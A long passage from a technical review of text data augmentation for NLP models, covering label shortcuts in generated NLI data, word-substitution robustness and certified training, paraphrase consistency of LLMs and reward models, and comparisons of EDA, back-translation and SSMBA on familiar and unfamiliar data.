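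Without selection or filtering, generated pairs can contain words that give away the label more strongly than those in crowdsourced pairs. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. BERT could then identify the label from the hypothesis alone in 86% to 96% of cases, compared with 72% for the human-written pairs. Wrong labels don't explain the difference, since Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of the labels in a sample from GPT-4, slightly more than for SNLI. But GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by writing that the people were swimming. "Swimming" appears about 16,000 times in its 134,000 hypotheses, and 92% of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions, so roughly a third of GPT-4's contradictions contain the word.

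The effect on word overlap seems to be milder. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 on MNLI, then continued training it on new pairs written by another copy of Llama 2. They expected accuracy on HANS to fall, but it did not fall consistently. Part of the explanation is that 92% of the pairs with complete word overlap were entailments in the generated data, compared with 90% in MNLI, so overlap predicted entailment only slightly better than before. Even so, more MNLI data usually raised accuracy on HANS more than generated data did, or lowered it less.

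### HANS scores of newer models

Large language models do much better on HANS than BERT did, without any augmentation aimed at it. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested pretrained Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The models did poorly on HANS with no examples in the prompt, but even one example helped a lot. They found almost no HANS text in the pretraining data they checked, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results.

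In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS without examples in the prompt. Fine-tuned BERT scored 84% and 52%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the best current models probably score higher. A HANS score can be misleading, however. When Min, Yang and Wein added a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MNLI. The extra information exaggerated small differences in wording, so the model answered "not entailed" more often.

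Results on related tests are mixed. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), six of 14 models were more than 95% accurate at judging whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises. But *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models mostly did better on sentence pairs involving metaphors when the two sentences shared more words. Sentence length also affected accuracy, so word overlap may not be the only cause.

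Small models still have the original problem. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B scores 52.3% on HANS, where guessing would give 50%. *UNMASK* (2026) finds shortcuts automatically and trains a model to rely on them less. With BERT, this raised accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs from 9.5% to 54.3% and lowered accuracy on MNLI by about one point. The 54.3% figure had a standard deviation of 18.9 points over three runs, so a single training run could give a very different result.

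## Does augmentation make models stable under rewording?

A model trained on reworded texts should keep its answer when someone rewords the input. However, augmentation helps much less when a program searches for a wording that makes the model answer wrongly than when the input is paraphrased at random.

### Flip rate and worst-case accuracy

The flip rate is the share of test texts for which the model's output changes after a rewording. Some researchers count only texts that the model originally answered correctly, so that the rate measures how often rewording makes a correct answer wrong.

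Worst-case accuracy is stricter. Let B(x) be the set of all allowed rewordings of a text x, including x itself. The model f gets credit for x only if f(x̂) equals the correct label y for every x̂ in B(x), so x counts as an error if the model fails on even one of what may be millions of variants.

A sentence with 10 replaceable words and 5 choices for each, including the original, has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 variants. If one variant in a thousand causes the model to make an error, four randomly reworded copies have a 0.4% chance of including such a variant, while a search program has nearly 10,000 of them to find.

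A model doesn't need to train on every variant. Each alternative word has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of appearing in at least one of the four copies, so training covers most of the words but rarely a harmful combination of them. Suppose each of the ten replacements raises or lowers a classifier's score by 0.1. In a random copy, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.3, but an attacker who picks a harmful word each time moves it by 1.0.

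### Certified training

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, compared ordinary training, random augmentation and a training method that guarantees robustness to word substitutions. They allowed up to eight replacements per word, chosen from close neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space, and used a language model to rule out implausible ones. This gives the median IMDb review 10³¹ variants, too many to test, so the researchers estimated upper and lower bounds on worst-case accuracy.

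The upper limit on worst-case accuracy comes from a genetic algorithm. It keeps 60 altered versions of a review and changes and combines them for 40 rounds to find one that the model gets wrong. The search can miss such a version, so true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the accuracy measured this way.

The lower limit comes from interval bound propagation. For each word, the method takes the vectors of all allowed replacements and records the smallest and largest value of every coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors. The method then computes, layer by layer, the range of values each number in the network can take when its inputs stay within their ranges. If even the least favourable output gives the right label, no combination of allowed substitutions can make the model misclassify the text.

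The ranges can be wider than necessary. Suppose each word has two coordinates, a and b, the classifier computes 2a − b, and a result above zero means a positive review. If "found" has the values 0.2 and 0.1, and "discovered" has 0.4 and 0.5, both words give 0.3. But the box allows any a from 0.2 to 0.4 and any b from 0.1 to 0.5, including combinations that belong to neither word, so the bounds on the result are −0.1 and 0.7. The method cannot certify the classifier because the lower bound is below zero.

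Certified training deals with this by adding the bound to the objective:

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss,

where κ is a weight between 0 and 1. Training then favours parameters for which the ranges stay narrow. The table gives the two limits on worst-case accuracy, in per cent, for a CNN on IMDb and a model that adds up word vectors on SNLI. Random augmentation added four copies per example.

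| Training | IMDb, lower limit | IMDb, upper limit | SNLI, lower limit | SNLI, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 7.9 | 2.3 | 40.5 |
| Random augmentation | 0.3 | 35.2 | 7.7 | 68.5 |
| Certified | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 | 75.0 |

Based on the upper limits, random augmentation achieved about 80% of the certified model's improvement on SNLI but only about 40% on IMDb. In SNLI, the attack could change only the hypothesis, which is short, so there were far fewer combinations to cover. On IMDb, even 64 copies per review did not bring augmentation near the certified model. The tiny lower limits for augmented models are less informative because the bounds are loose for any network that was not trained with them.

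The errors fit the argument about combinations. The attack fooled the certified CNN only when changing a couple of words was enough, but it could also fool the augmented CNN by changing many words at once.

Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered IMDb reviews from 89% to 81% and made each pass through the data take two to four times as long. Giving all interchangeable words the same vector, a simpler way to seek stability, would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", because chains of neighbours connect them.

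The method also works poorly with deep networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grow exponentially with depth and become useless for BERT. The paper's alternative certified 76.45% of IMDb reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. Such guarantees cover only the substitutions on the list.

### Synonyms that change the meaning

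Worst-case scores assume that every allowed substitution leaves the correct label unchanged. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* for two attack programs, TextFooler and the genetic attack that Jia and colleagues adapted. People rated whether the altered texts kept their meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree" and 5 "strongly agree". The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack. In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack even though most readers would probably also call the altered text negative.

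Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's similarity limits until people on average agreed, or very nearly agreed, that the meaning was the same, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDb, and from 86.6–95.1% to 5.3–14.8% on four other datasets. The limits on meaning mattered much more than the grammar checker. Removing the limit on word similarity raised success on IMDb to 87.1%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 15.0%.

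A low worst-case score can therefore come from bad synonyms as well as from an unstable model. The ratings don't carry over directly to the results of Jia and colleagues, who limited drift in meaning by comparing every substitution with the original text and not letting the program replace a word twice. The stricter attack's tight limits also throw out good synonyms, which hides some real weaknesses, and they still let some bad ones through. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that similarity filters accepted words that change the meaning, and that a grammar checker missed most wrong verb forms.

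Adding successful attacks to the training data did not help either. Morris and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews together with 7,382 examples from TextFooler or 825 from the stricter version. Robustness to the two attacks did not change significantly in either case over five runs. This may be because the examples exploited the old model's weak points, and a newly trained model has different ones.

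### Two methods from 2021

Researchers have also tried augmentation before fine-tuning. In *Back-Translated Task-Adaptive Pretraining*, Lee, Kim and Kang (2021) pretrained BERT and RoBERTa further on the task's texts, then on 20 back-translations of each text, and finally fine-tuned them on the original labelled examples. Further pretraining uses no labels, so a bad translation cannot produce a mislabelled example.

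The classifiers were tested on text with synonyms, typing errors, changed names and numbers, or back-translated wording. Augmentation generally raised accuracy on the altered texts more than further pretraining on the original texts alone. The gains on back-translated text are the least surprising, because the same translation system produced the training and test paraphrases. Accuracy gains on altered text don't prove greater stability, because a classifier that improves on unaltered text will usually do better on reworded text too. On SST-2, for example, back-translation raised BERT's accuracy on unaltered sentences from 90.6% to 92.4%.

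*Virtual Data Augmentation* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) augments word vectors rather than text. At each position in a sentence, a masked language model such as BERT estimates the probability of every word in the vocabulary. The method adds random noise to these probabilities and uses them to mix all the words' vectors into a new one, which need not correspond to any real word. A consistency loss keeps predictions on the original and mixed vectors close. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent, without and with the method.

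| Model | Yelp | IMDb | AG News | MR film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 48.7 → 53.3 | 31.0 → 30.7 | 32.7 → 45.0 | 21.0 → 33.9 |
| RoBERTa | 50.0 → 64.3 | 23.3 → 21.0 | 46.4 → 49.7 | 34.4 → 43.9 |

Accuracy without an attack changed by at most one point, so the method avoided the loss of accuracy that comes with certified training. But accuracy under attack stayed below 50% in six of the eight cases, and it did not improve on IMDb. An attacker has more combinations to choose from in long reviews, which may partly explain this, but would not explain the gain on Yelp.

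### How much language models' answers vary now

Research on large language models mostly tests them on ordinary paraphrases rather than searching for the worst one. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and tested 34 models on all versions. On average, a model chose more than one answer across the versions for 15% to 30% of the questions. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases, although their ranking hardly changed.

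The least accurate models were often very consistent. Six of them had nearly identical scores of 22% to 27% on every benchmark, about what a model would get by always picking the same option. Consistency correlated negatively with accuracy among models with up to 15 billion parameters (−0.51) and positively among larger ones (0.79).

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let models answer freely. They filtered the paraphrases with a language model and a test for entailment in both directions. They also switched off random sampling, so that the same wording should always get the same answer. They graded each answer as correct, incorrect or, for factual questions only, "not attempted". These are the results for GPT-4.1, in per cent.

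| | SimpleQA (facts) | TruthfulQA (facts) | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original wording | 38.3 | 76.3 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Average accuracy, all wordings | 37.4 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Questions whose most common grade differs from the original's | 13.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Questions with more than one grade | 29.7 | 21.0 | 15.1 | 7.7 |

Average accuracy hides much of this variation because gains and losses cancel. On SimpleQA, accuracy fell by less than a point, yet nearly a third of the questions received more than one grade. In the most extreme case, a small Qwen 3 model on TruthfulQA had the same accuracy for the original wording and for the majority of wordings, but the grade differed on 23.1% of the questions.

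Some of the conflicts probably come from faulty paraphrases. In a check of about 1,250 pairs, human checkers agreed that both questions meant the same thing 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. If each question had five paraphrases and 2% of paraphrases were faulty, about 10% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. That could explain a good part of the 15.1% on GSM8K, where most conflicts affect only a minority of wordings. However, stricter validation did not change the study's conclusions.

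Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, and letting them reason at length before answering also made them more consistent. GPT-4.1 was among the newest models in the study but is several generations old, so the best current models probably vary less.

Earlier work reviewed in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) found that general training on instructions raises average performance but leaves sensitivity to wording largely intact. That sensitivity also depends on the kind of rewording. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images and found that simple word substitutions changed the fewest answers, so synonym replacement trains these models on the rewording they already handle best. Paraphrases that switched between asking about the presence and the absence of something, without changing the meaning, flipped 25% to 35% of answers.

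### Reward models and unfamiliar rewordings

Stability is particularly important for reward models, which score responses to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train other language models, so if the scores depend on superficial wording, training can raise them without improving the responses.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters pairs of better and worse responses in 28 ways that should not change which one is better, including paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and changes to an answer's format. Leading reward models often became much less accurate, and some did worse than guessing. In mathematics, swapping the formats of the right and wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Rankings also changed, unlike in the study by Lunardi and colleagues. The best of seven reward models of the usual type lost first place after 18 of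 the 28 alterations.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model in three ways: on the original responses, with paraphrased copies added, and with a penalty of

α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where r is the score, x the prompt, y a response, ỹ its paraphrase and α a weight, here 10. This is a consistency loss for scores. Each entry below gives results for ordinary training, added copies and the penalty, in that order. Accuracy is in per cent and the drops are in percentage points.

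| Type of prompt | Accuracy, original pairs | Drop on paraphrases | Drop on other alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 93.0 / 90.5 | 5.0 / 3.1 / 1.4 | 15.9 / 12.7 / 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 / 67.5 / 66.4 | 6.6 / 6.8 / 6.4 | 17.1 / 13.3 / 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 79.8 / 78.9 | 11.8 / 2.4 / 3.9 | 9.1 / 7.4 / 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 85.2 / 84.9 | 4.9 / 4.9 / 5.5 | 21.9 / 19.3 / 16.6 |

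The last column is the best evidence that stability can carry over to kinds of rewording absent from training. Added copies reduced the drop on other alterations for every type of prompt, and the penalty reduced it further. Oddly, the drop on paraphrases themselves stayed about the same for difficult chat and reasoning.

Part of the improvement in stability is an artefact, because the more stable models started from lower accuracy, so their accuracy had less room to fall. Across all altered pairs, the model trained with the penalty was still more accurate than the ordinarily trained model on chat (82.6% against 78.3%), difficult chat and reasoning. On safety it was less accurate both before and after the alterations.

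The penalty also made the reward model better at selecting responses. When it picked the best of 64 responses from a language model, another language model acting as judge preferred its choices to those of the ordinary reward model. The judge also preferred responses from a model fine-tuned on such choices, with a win rate of up to 59%.

Hejabi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar outcome, in which training on paraphrased instructions improved accuracy by an average of 2.5% over further instruction training alone. The test instructions had typing errors, substituted words, random text at the end or wording in other languages. But such gains don't always transfer to other kinds of changes. EDA's edits made the NLI model of Gokhale and colleagues worse on swapped characters, and two of the consistency losses that Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested had little effect when the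 misleading hint moved to the end of the prompt. Varied paraphrases may transfer better than a narrow type of edit, but none of these experiments compared the two directly.

### Averaging over rewordings at test time

Rewording can also be useful without any training. A program gives a model several rewordings of a question, takes the most common answer and measures confidence by the share of versions that produced it. If seven of ten versions lead to the same answer, the confidence is 0.7. The method depends on models being unstable, because a perfectly stable model would always have a confidence of 1.

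Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Data Augmentation on Confidence Estimation for LLMs*, tested this with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on commonsense, law and mathematics questions. They measured calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident on a group of questions but right on only 65% of them, the gap is 25 points. The table gives the mean over all models and datasets.

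| Source of the different answers | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|
| Same wording, answers sampled at random | 25.2 |
| Paraphrases by a language model | 47.1 |
| Back-translation | 25.1 |
| Random insertion | 24.7 |
| Random swap | 24.4 |
| Synonym replacement | 21.7 |
| Random deletion | 21.2 |
| Random combinations of edits | 20.1 |

Crude edits did better than back-translation, perhaps because back-translation changes too little to reveal an unstable answer. The result for paraphrases comes largely from mathematics, where the error was between 46 and 67 points, and the paraphrases may have changed the problems. Synonym replacement worked particularly well in mathematics, where it lowered the error from 11.5 points to 6.2 in the paper's table, or 6.0 in its text.

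These models are overconfident, so anything that makes their answers disagree more tends to lower calibration error. With random combinations of edits, average confidence in wrong answers to law questions fell from 0.84 to 0.72. The paper does not report how far confidence in correct answers fell, so it is unclear how much better the method separates right answers from wrong ones.

Taking the most common result over several wordings does little to improve accuracy. Faghih and colleagues found that it changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by between −3.5 and +0.1 points on their four benchmarks. They also had seven models paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering. Six gave more correct answers, but some did so mainly because they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of all questions, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

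## The methods compared on familiar and unfamiliar data

Papers that introduce an augmentation method are a poor guide to how much it improves accuracy. Studies that compare several methods, with equal effort on each, are more useful. They mostly find small effects for pretrained models on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Fewer of them also test on data from another source, where the effects are also small and sometimes negative.

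### Equal tuning for every method

In one of the most careful in-distribution comparisons, Longpre and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa with EDA, with back-translation and with neither. Five of the six datasets were for classification: SST-2 and RT (film review sentiment), SUBJ, TREC and MNLI. The sixth, STS-B, involves rating how similar two sentences are. Training sets had 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 examples, or all available examples, which never exceeded 8,700.

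They tuned each combination of model, dataset, size and method separately:

1. Try 30 random choices of learning rate, number of epochs and dropout (how often training switches off random parts of the network), with three runs each. For EDA and back-translation, the search also covers the number of added copies, from half to twice the size of the training set.
2. Train the best choice 20 times with different random seeds.
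3. Keep the ten runs with the highest validation accuracy and average their test accuracy.

The search over epochs let the unaugmented models train for as long as was useful, so any gain from augmentation is less likely to be due only to extra training steps.

The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, from the better of the two methods, except in the first two rows, which give Wei and Zou's results for EDA alone. Wei and Zou used five datasets, three of which are also used in the other rows.

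| Model | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no pretraining | +3.8 | | +0.7 | | +0.9 |
| CNN, no pretraining | +2.1 | | +0.8 | | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +1.23 | +0.82 | +0.78 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.02 | +0.22 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.03 |

Even these small numbers overstate the benefit of augmentation, because the better of two methods will usually score slightly above the baseline even if neither helps. If each score has random noise of half a point, picking the higher of two adds about 0.3 points on average. The two methods together also had twice as many tuning runs as the baseline.

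Much of BERT's gain comes from a single dataset, MNLI. Averaging the paper's results for the other datasets gives a gain of just under one point with 500 examples and 0.3 to 0.8 points with more.

The paper's description of its significance test is confusing. On the most plausible reading, augmentation brought a significant gain in 57% of comparisons for BERT, 15% for XLNet and 13% for RoBERTa. It also brought a significant loss in 28% of comparisons for RoBERTa.

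The choice of method hardly mattered. With BERT, back-translation outperformed EDA in 60% of cases, by an average of 0.18 points. With the other two models, it did so in 53% of cases and by a smaller margin.

### Does pretraining supply the same variety?

Longpre and colleagues suggest that pretraining already gives a model the practice with varied wording and sentence structure that augmentation was supposed to provide. BERT had the least pretraining of the three models and gained the most from augmentation, as expected if they are right. But the models also differ in their training objectives, and three models are too few to tell which difference explains the result.

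Their other evidence is the set of film reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly without augmentation but an LSTM classified correctly only with it. These reviews contain many rare words, but they are also unusual in other ways. One complains that British filmmakers have "strip-mined" a successful formula, and only 34% of the set is positive, compared with half of all reviews.

This shows that pretraining helps with unusual reviews, but it is weaker evidence about what augmentation did. The LSTM is unlikely to have learned from EDA what "strip-mined" means in a film review. Unusual reviews are probably the hardest for a small network, so any small improvement to the LSTM might have corrected the same errors.

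The exception is BERT on MNLI, where augmentation added up to four points. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training pairs | BERT | with EDA | with back-translation | RoBERTa | with EDA | with back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47.3 | 50.0 | 49.2 | 63.3 | 61.2 | 60.9 |
| 1,000 | 54.2 | 56.9 | 58.2 | 73.2 | 71.1 | 72.0 |
| All (8,000) | 72.9 | 73.9 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.3 |

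Longpre and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that NLI is hard to learn from so few examples. The other is that augmentation may weaken clues such as the link between "not" and contradiction by spreading them more evenly across the labels.

The second reason is doubtful. A reworded contradiction keeps its label and usually its "not", so the copy preserves the link between the two. Random deletion sometimes removes the "not" from a contradiction, but none of the edits is designed to add one to an entailment. Neither reason explains why RoBERTa lost accuracy on the same 500 pairs. BERT may simply have had more left to learn, since 47% is not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

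Replacing BERT with RoBERTa added 16 points with 500 pairs and 19 points with 1,000, far more than any augmentation method in the study.

### Ten or twenty examples

If augmentation helps pretrained models at all, it should help when there are even fewer training examples. Piedboeuf and Langlais tested BERT with 10 and 20 training examples on five datasets: SST-2, TREC, SNIPS and two versions of an irony detection task. They added ten new texts per original and averaged the scores over 15 runs. The scores, in per cent, are accuracy for two-class tasks and F1 for the others.

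| Added to the training set | 10 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Exact copies | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| EDA | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| Back-translations | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3.5 | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| New examples by GPT-3.5, given three real ones | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| More real examples | 66.1 | 70.7 |

No method that reworded the originals clearly beat copying them. New examples written by GPT-3.5 did much better on average, but results varied widely between tasks. With ten originals, the new examples raised accuracy on the SST-2 film reviews from 62.4% to 87.7%, above the 82.3% from real examples, but lowered it on irony detection from 54.1% to 49.2%. GPT-3.5 could evidently write typical film reviews on request, and may have trained on many real ones, while ironic tweets are probably harder for it to write.

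Careful fine-tuning also improves the baseline. Earlier studies had reported 52.9% for BERT on a small sample of SST-2 without augmentation, and Piedboeuf and Langlais raised this to 60.6% with more patient fine-tuning alone. However, they used several hundred labelled validation examples to decide when to stop training, which a project with ten labelled texts would not have.

### SSMBA: hide words and refill them

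All of these tests used data from the same source as the training set. Longpre and colleagues thought augmentation might still help on data from other sources if pretraining had not already covered it. They cited their own question answering experiments, in which back-translation had not helped on unfamiliar datasets.

Ng and colleagues designed SSMBA, short for Self-Supervised Manifold Based Data Augmentation, specifically for unfamiliar data. It makes each new text as follows:

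1. Choose a share of the tokens at random. Hide 80% of the chosen tokens behind a mask, replace 10% with random tokens and leave 10% alone.
2. Have a masked language model, here RoBERTa, predict what belongs in the chosen positions, and draw a token from its predictions for each one.
3. Keep the original label, or let a classifier trained on the original data assign a new one.

The "manifold" in the name is the set of texts that people might plausibly write. The first step usually takes a sentence out of this set, and the second brings it back to a different point nearby. EDA also damages the sentence but has no second step to repair it.

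If the program hides "cold" and "rude" in "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude", RoBERTa might fill the gaps with "hot" and "friendly". The new sentence would be a harmful training example with its original negative label, but a decent classifier would relabel it as positive, making it useful.

To test the design choices, Ng and colleagues trained a CNN on reviews of baby clothing and measured its accuracy on reviews of other clothing. Changing 45% of the tokens worked best. Changing 95% still beat no augmentation, although very little of the original review can have survived. In NLI, however, large changes lowered accuracy below the baseline.

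Drawing from all of RoBERTa's predictions worked better than drawing only from the most probable ones, much as unrestricted sampling did in machine translation. The size of the masked model made little difference, since the smallest gave a gain of 0.73 points and the largest 0.78. SSMBA helped at almost every training set size between 24 and 25,000 reviews.

When the labelling classifier was accurate enough, new labels helped, and the best choice was a soft label, which records the classifier's probability for every class. Otherwise, keeping the old label was better.

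### Results on unfamiliar domains

For the main comparison, Ng and colleagues trained each model on one domain and tested it on that domain and related ones. The sentiment data were Amazon reviews from ten product categories, Amazon clothing reviews from four subcategories, Yelp restaurant reviews, and film reviews from SST-2 and IMDb. The sentiment classifiers were an RNN and a CNN, neither pretrained. For NLI, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on single genres of MNLI and on single rounds of ANLI, a dataset that writers built in three rounds by trying to fool a model.

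Each entry gives in-distribution accuracy followed by OOD accuracy, in per cent. "BERT replacement" is the label-conditioned method of Wu and colleagues.

| Augmentation | Sentiment, RNN | Sentiment, CNN | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.16 / 66.17 | 71.68 / 67.63 | 84.29 / 80.61 | 42.54 / 43.80 |
| EDA | 67.56 / 63.55 | 69.13 / 65.65 | 83.44 / 80.34 | 45.59 / 42.77 |
| BERT replacement | 70.62 / 66.57 | 71.65 / 67.49 | 84.24 / 80.34 | 46.68 / 43.53 |
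| Back-translation | 70.64 / 66.53 | 71.77 / 67.89 | 84.24 / 80.99 | 45.85 / 42.89 |
| SSMBA | 70.96 / 67.31 | 72.11 / 68.33 | 85.71 / 82.44 | 48.46 / 43.80 |

The paper prints 70.17 for the RNN's in-distribution accuracy with BERT replacement, but its scores for the separate datasets average 70.62.

On sentiment, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose or fell together. EDA lowered the RNN's accuracy by 2.6 points on both, while SSMBA raised it by 0.8 points in distribution and 1.1 points out of distribution. The accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar reviews was 4.0 points without augmentation and 3.7 with SSMBA. Most of the out-of-distribution gain therefore came from a better classifier overall, and only a little from a smaller drop in accuracy when the domain changed.

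On ANLI, by contrast, all four methods raised in-distribution accuracy by three to six points, but none raised OOD accuracy. EDA and back-translation lowered it by about one point each. A developer who tested only on familiar data would not have seen that the methods gave no benefit on the other rounds. The OOD losses are small for an average of five runs and may be noise, but the contrast with the in-distribution gains is too large to dismiss. Perhaps the edited copies taught RoBERTa more about the tricks that writers used in one round, which were of little use in another.

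SSMBA's gain of 1.8 points on unfamiliar MNLI genres is the best result for augmentation in this comparison. In the sentiment experiments, the networks had no pretraining, so RoBERTa's suggestions may have helped simply by transferring knowledge from its own pretraining. That explanation mostly doesn't apply to MNLI, where the classifier was itself RoBERTa.

SSMBA had an advantage in tuning. Ng and colleagues chose its labelling method and the share of changed tokens for each dataset, using in-distribution validation data. For the other methods they used public implementations, and the altered copies these methods produce normally keep the original label. The results don't show whether EDA or back-translation would have matched SSMBA if their copies had also been given new labels.

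### Why EDA hurt here

EDA raised accuracy in Wei and Zou's experiments but lowered it by more than two points in these experiments, although both used small networks without pretraining. The two sets of experiments differ in at least three ways that could have affected the results.

Training set size is the best-supported explanation for the difference in results. Wei and Zou found their largest gain with 500 examples, whereas Ng and colleagues trained on 25,000 reviews per domain for Amazon and Yelp, and on 46,000 and 66,000 texts for the two film datasets. With more data, there is less random error for the augmented copies to remove, but unnatural text and wrong labels still do harm. When Karimi and colleagues reran EDA, they also found losses of more than a point with 2,000 or more examples, so the result on large sets is not unique to Ng and colleagues' study.

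The effect of text length is harder to assess. At EDA's usual setting of 10%, a Yelp review of 138 tokens would get about 14 edits. The RNN lost 4.1 points on Yelp in distribution, the largest loss on any dataset. But it lost slightly more on clothing reviews, which average 35 tokens, than on general Amazon reviews, which average 67.

The third difference is the task. Amazon and Yelp reviews have one to five stars, so a synonym that strengthens or weakens an adjective can move a review between four stars and five. Wei and Zou's sentiment tasks had only positive and negative labels. Fine-grained labels can't be the whole explanation either, because the RNN also lost 2.3 points in distribution on the film reviews, which have two labels.

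EDA did help on unfamiliar data in one case, raising the CNN's accuracy across the two film datasets from 72.1% to 74.2%. The RNN's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 68.3% on the same data, so the gain may have more to do with the CNN than with film reviews.

### Harder tests of unfamiliar data

An OOD result is more informative when the test data are less familiar. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, criticised earlier studies for using easy tests. Their model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on Amazon and 92.7% on IMDb, so IMDb was not a harder test for it. They also measured how similar datasets were by comparing their average text vectors. SST and IMDb, which both contain film reviews, scored 85 out of 100, one of the highest values.

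Their benchmark, BOSS, pairs one large training dataset per task with three test datasets from other sources, chosen for low similarity and a large drop in accuracy. They fine-tuned T5, a pretrained model that treats every task as text generation, with and without EDA. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Test data | Without EDA | With EDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (in distribution) | 90.94 | 91.66 |
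| | DynaSent, partly written to fool models | 47.38 | 46.39 |
| | SemEval, tweets | 49.90 | 48.02 |
| | SST, film reviews | 75.16 | 75.82 |
| NLI | MNLI (in distribution) | 89.40 | 65.57 |
| | ANLI | 36.19 | 34.50 |
| | ContractNLI, contracts | 37.06 | 46.25 |
| | WANLI | 63.32 | 46.40 |

In sentiment analysis, EDA raised scores by 0.7 points on in-distribution data and lowered them by an average of 0.7 points on out-of-distribution data. These are single scores without a measure of spread, so the safest reading is that EDA had no effect.

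The NLI results probably reflect a failed training run. EDA lowered the MNLI score by 24 points here, compared with less than one point for Ng and colleagues and about two on SNLI for Gokhale and colleagues. The nine-point gain on ContractNLI is also suspect. Two other models that did badly on NLI both scored exactly 46.29% on ContractNLI, which suggests that a model can reach about 46% there by giving the same label almost every time. For toxicity detection, the scores with and without EDA are identical to the second decimal on all four datasets, most likely because of a copying error.

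Yuan and colleagues also tested four methods that don't reword text. The most successful, FreeLB, adds small disturbances to the word vectors during training, chosen to worsen the model's predictions. It improved results on more than half of the datasets, but no method did well on all the datasets of any task. The researchers concluded that plain fine-tuning was still a strong baseline.

Yuan and colleagues' analysis of plain fine-tuning, which varied model size, training time and the amount of data, helps explain why sentiment and NLI behaved differently for Ng and colleagues. In sentiment analysis, OOD accuracy rose steadily with in-distribution accuracy, but more slowly. In NLI, OOD accuracy often fell at first and recovered later. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model first learns shortcuts such as word overlap, which raise its score on MNLI but cause errors on other datasets. A method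 that speeds up learning on familiar data could therefore lower OOD accuracy for a while.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, did not test augmentation, but their results help show how large its effects are by comparison. They fine-tuned 19 pretrained models on eight tasks and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. Scores fell by about 20% on average relative to familiar data. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, while people fell from 87.1 to 80.1. On unfamiliar data, BERT-base scored 64.1 and RoBERTa-large 71.6, a difference four times as large as SSMBA's best gain on such data.

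The average again obscures the differences between easy and hard tests. After training on SST-2, ELECTRA-large scored 94.7% on reviews from other sources, higher than people at 92.4%. On grammar judgements, it scored 37.9, while people scored 59.0.

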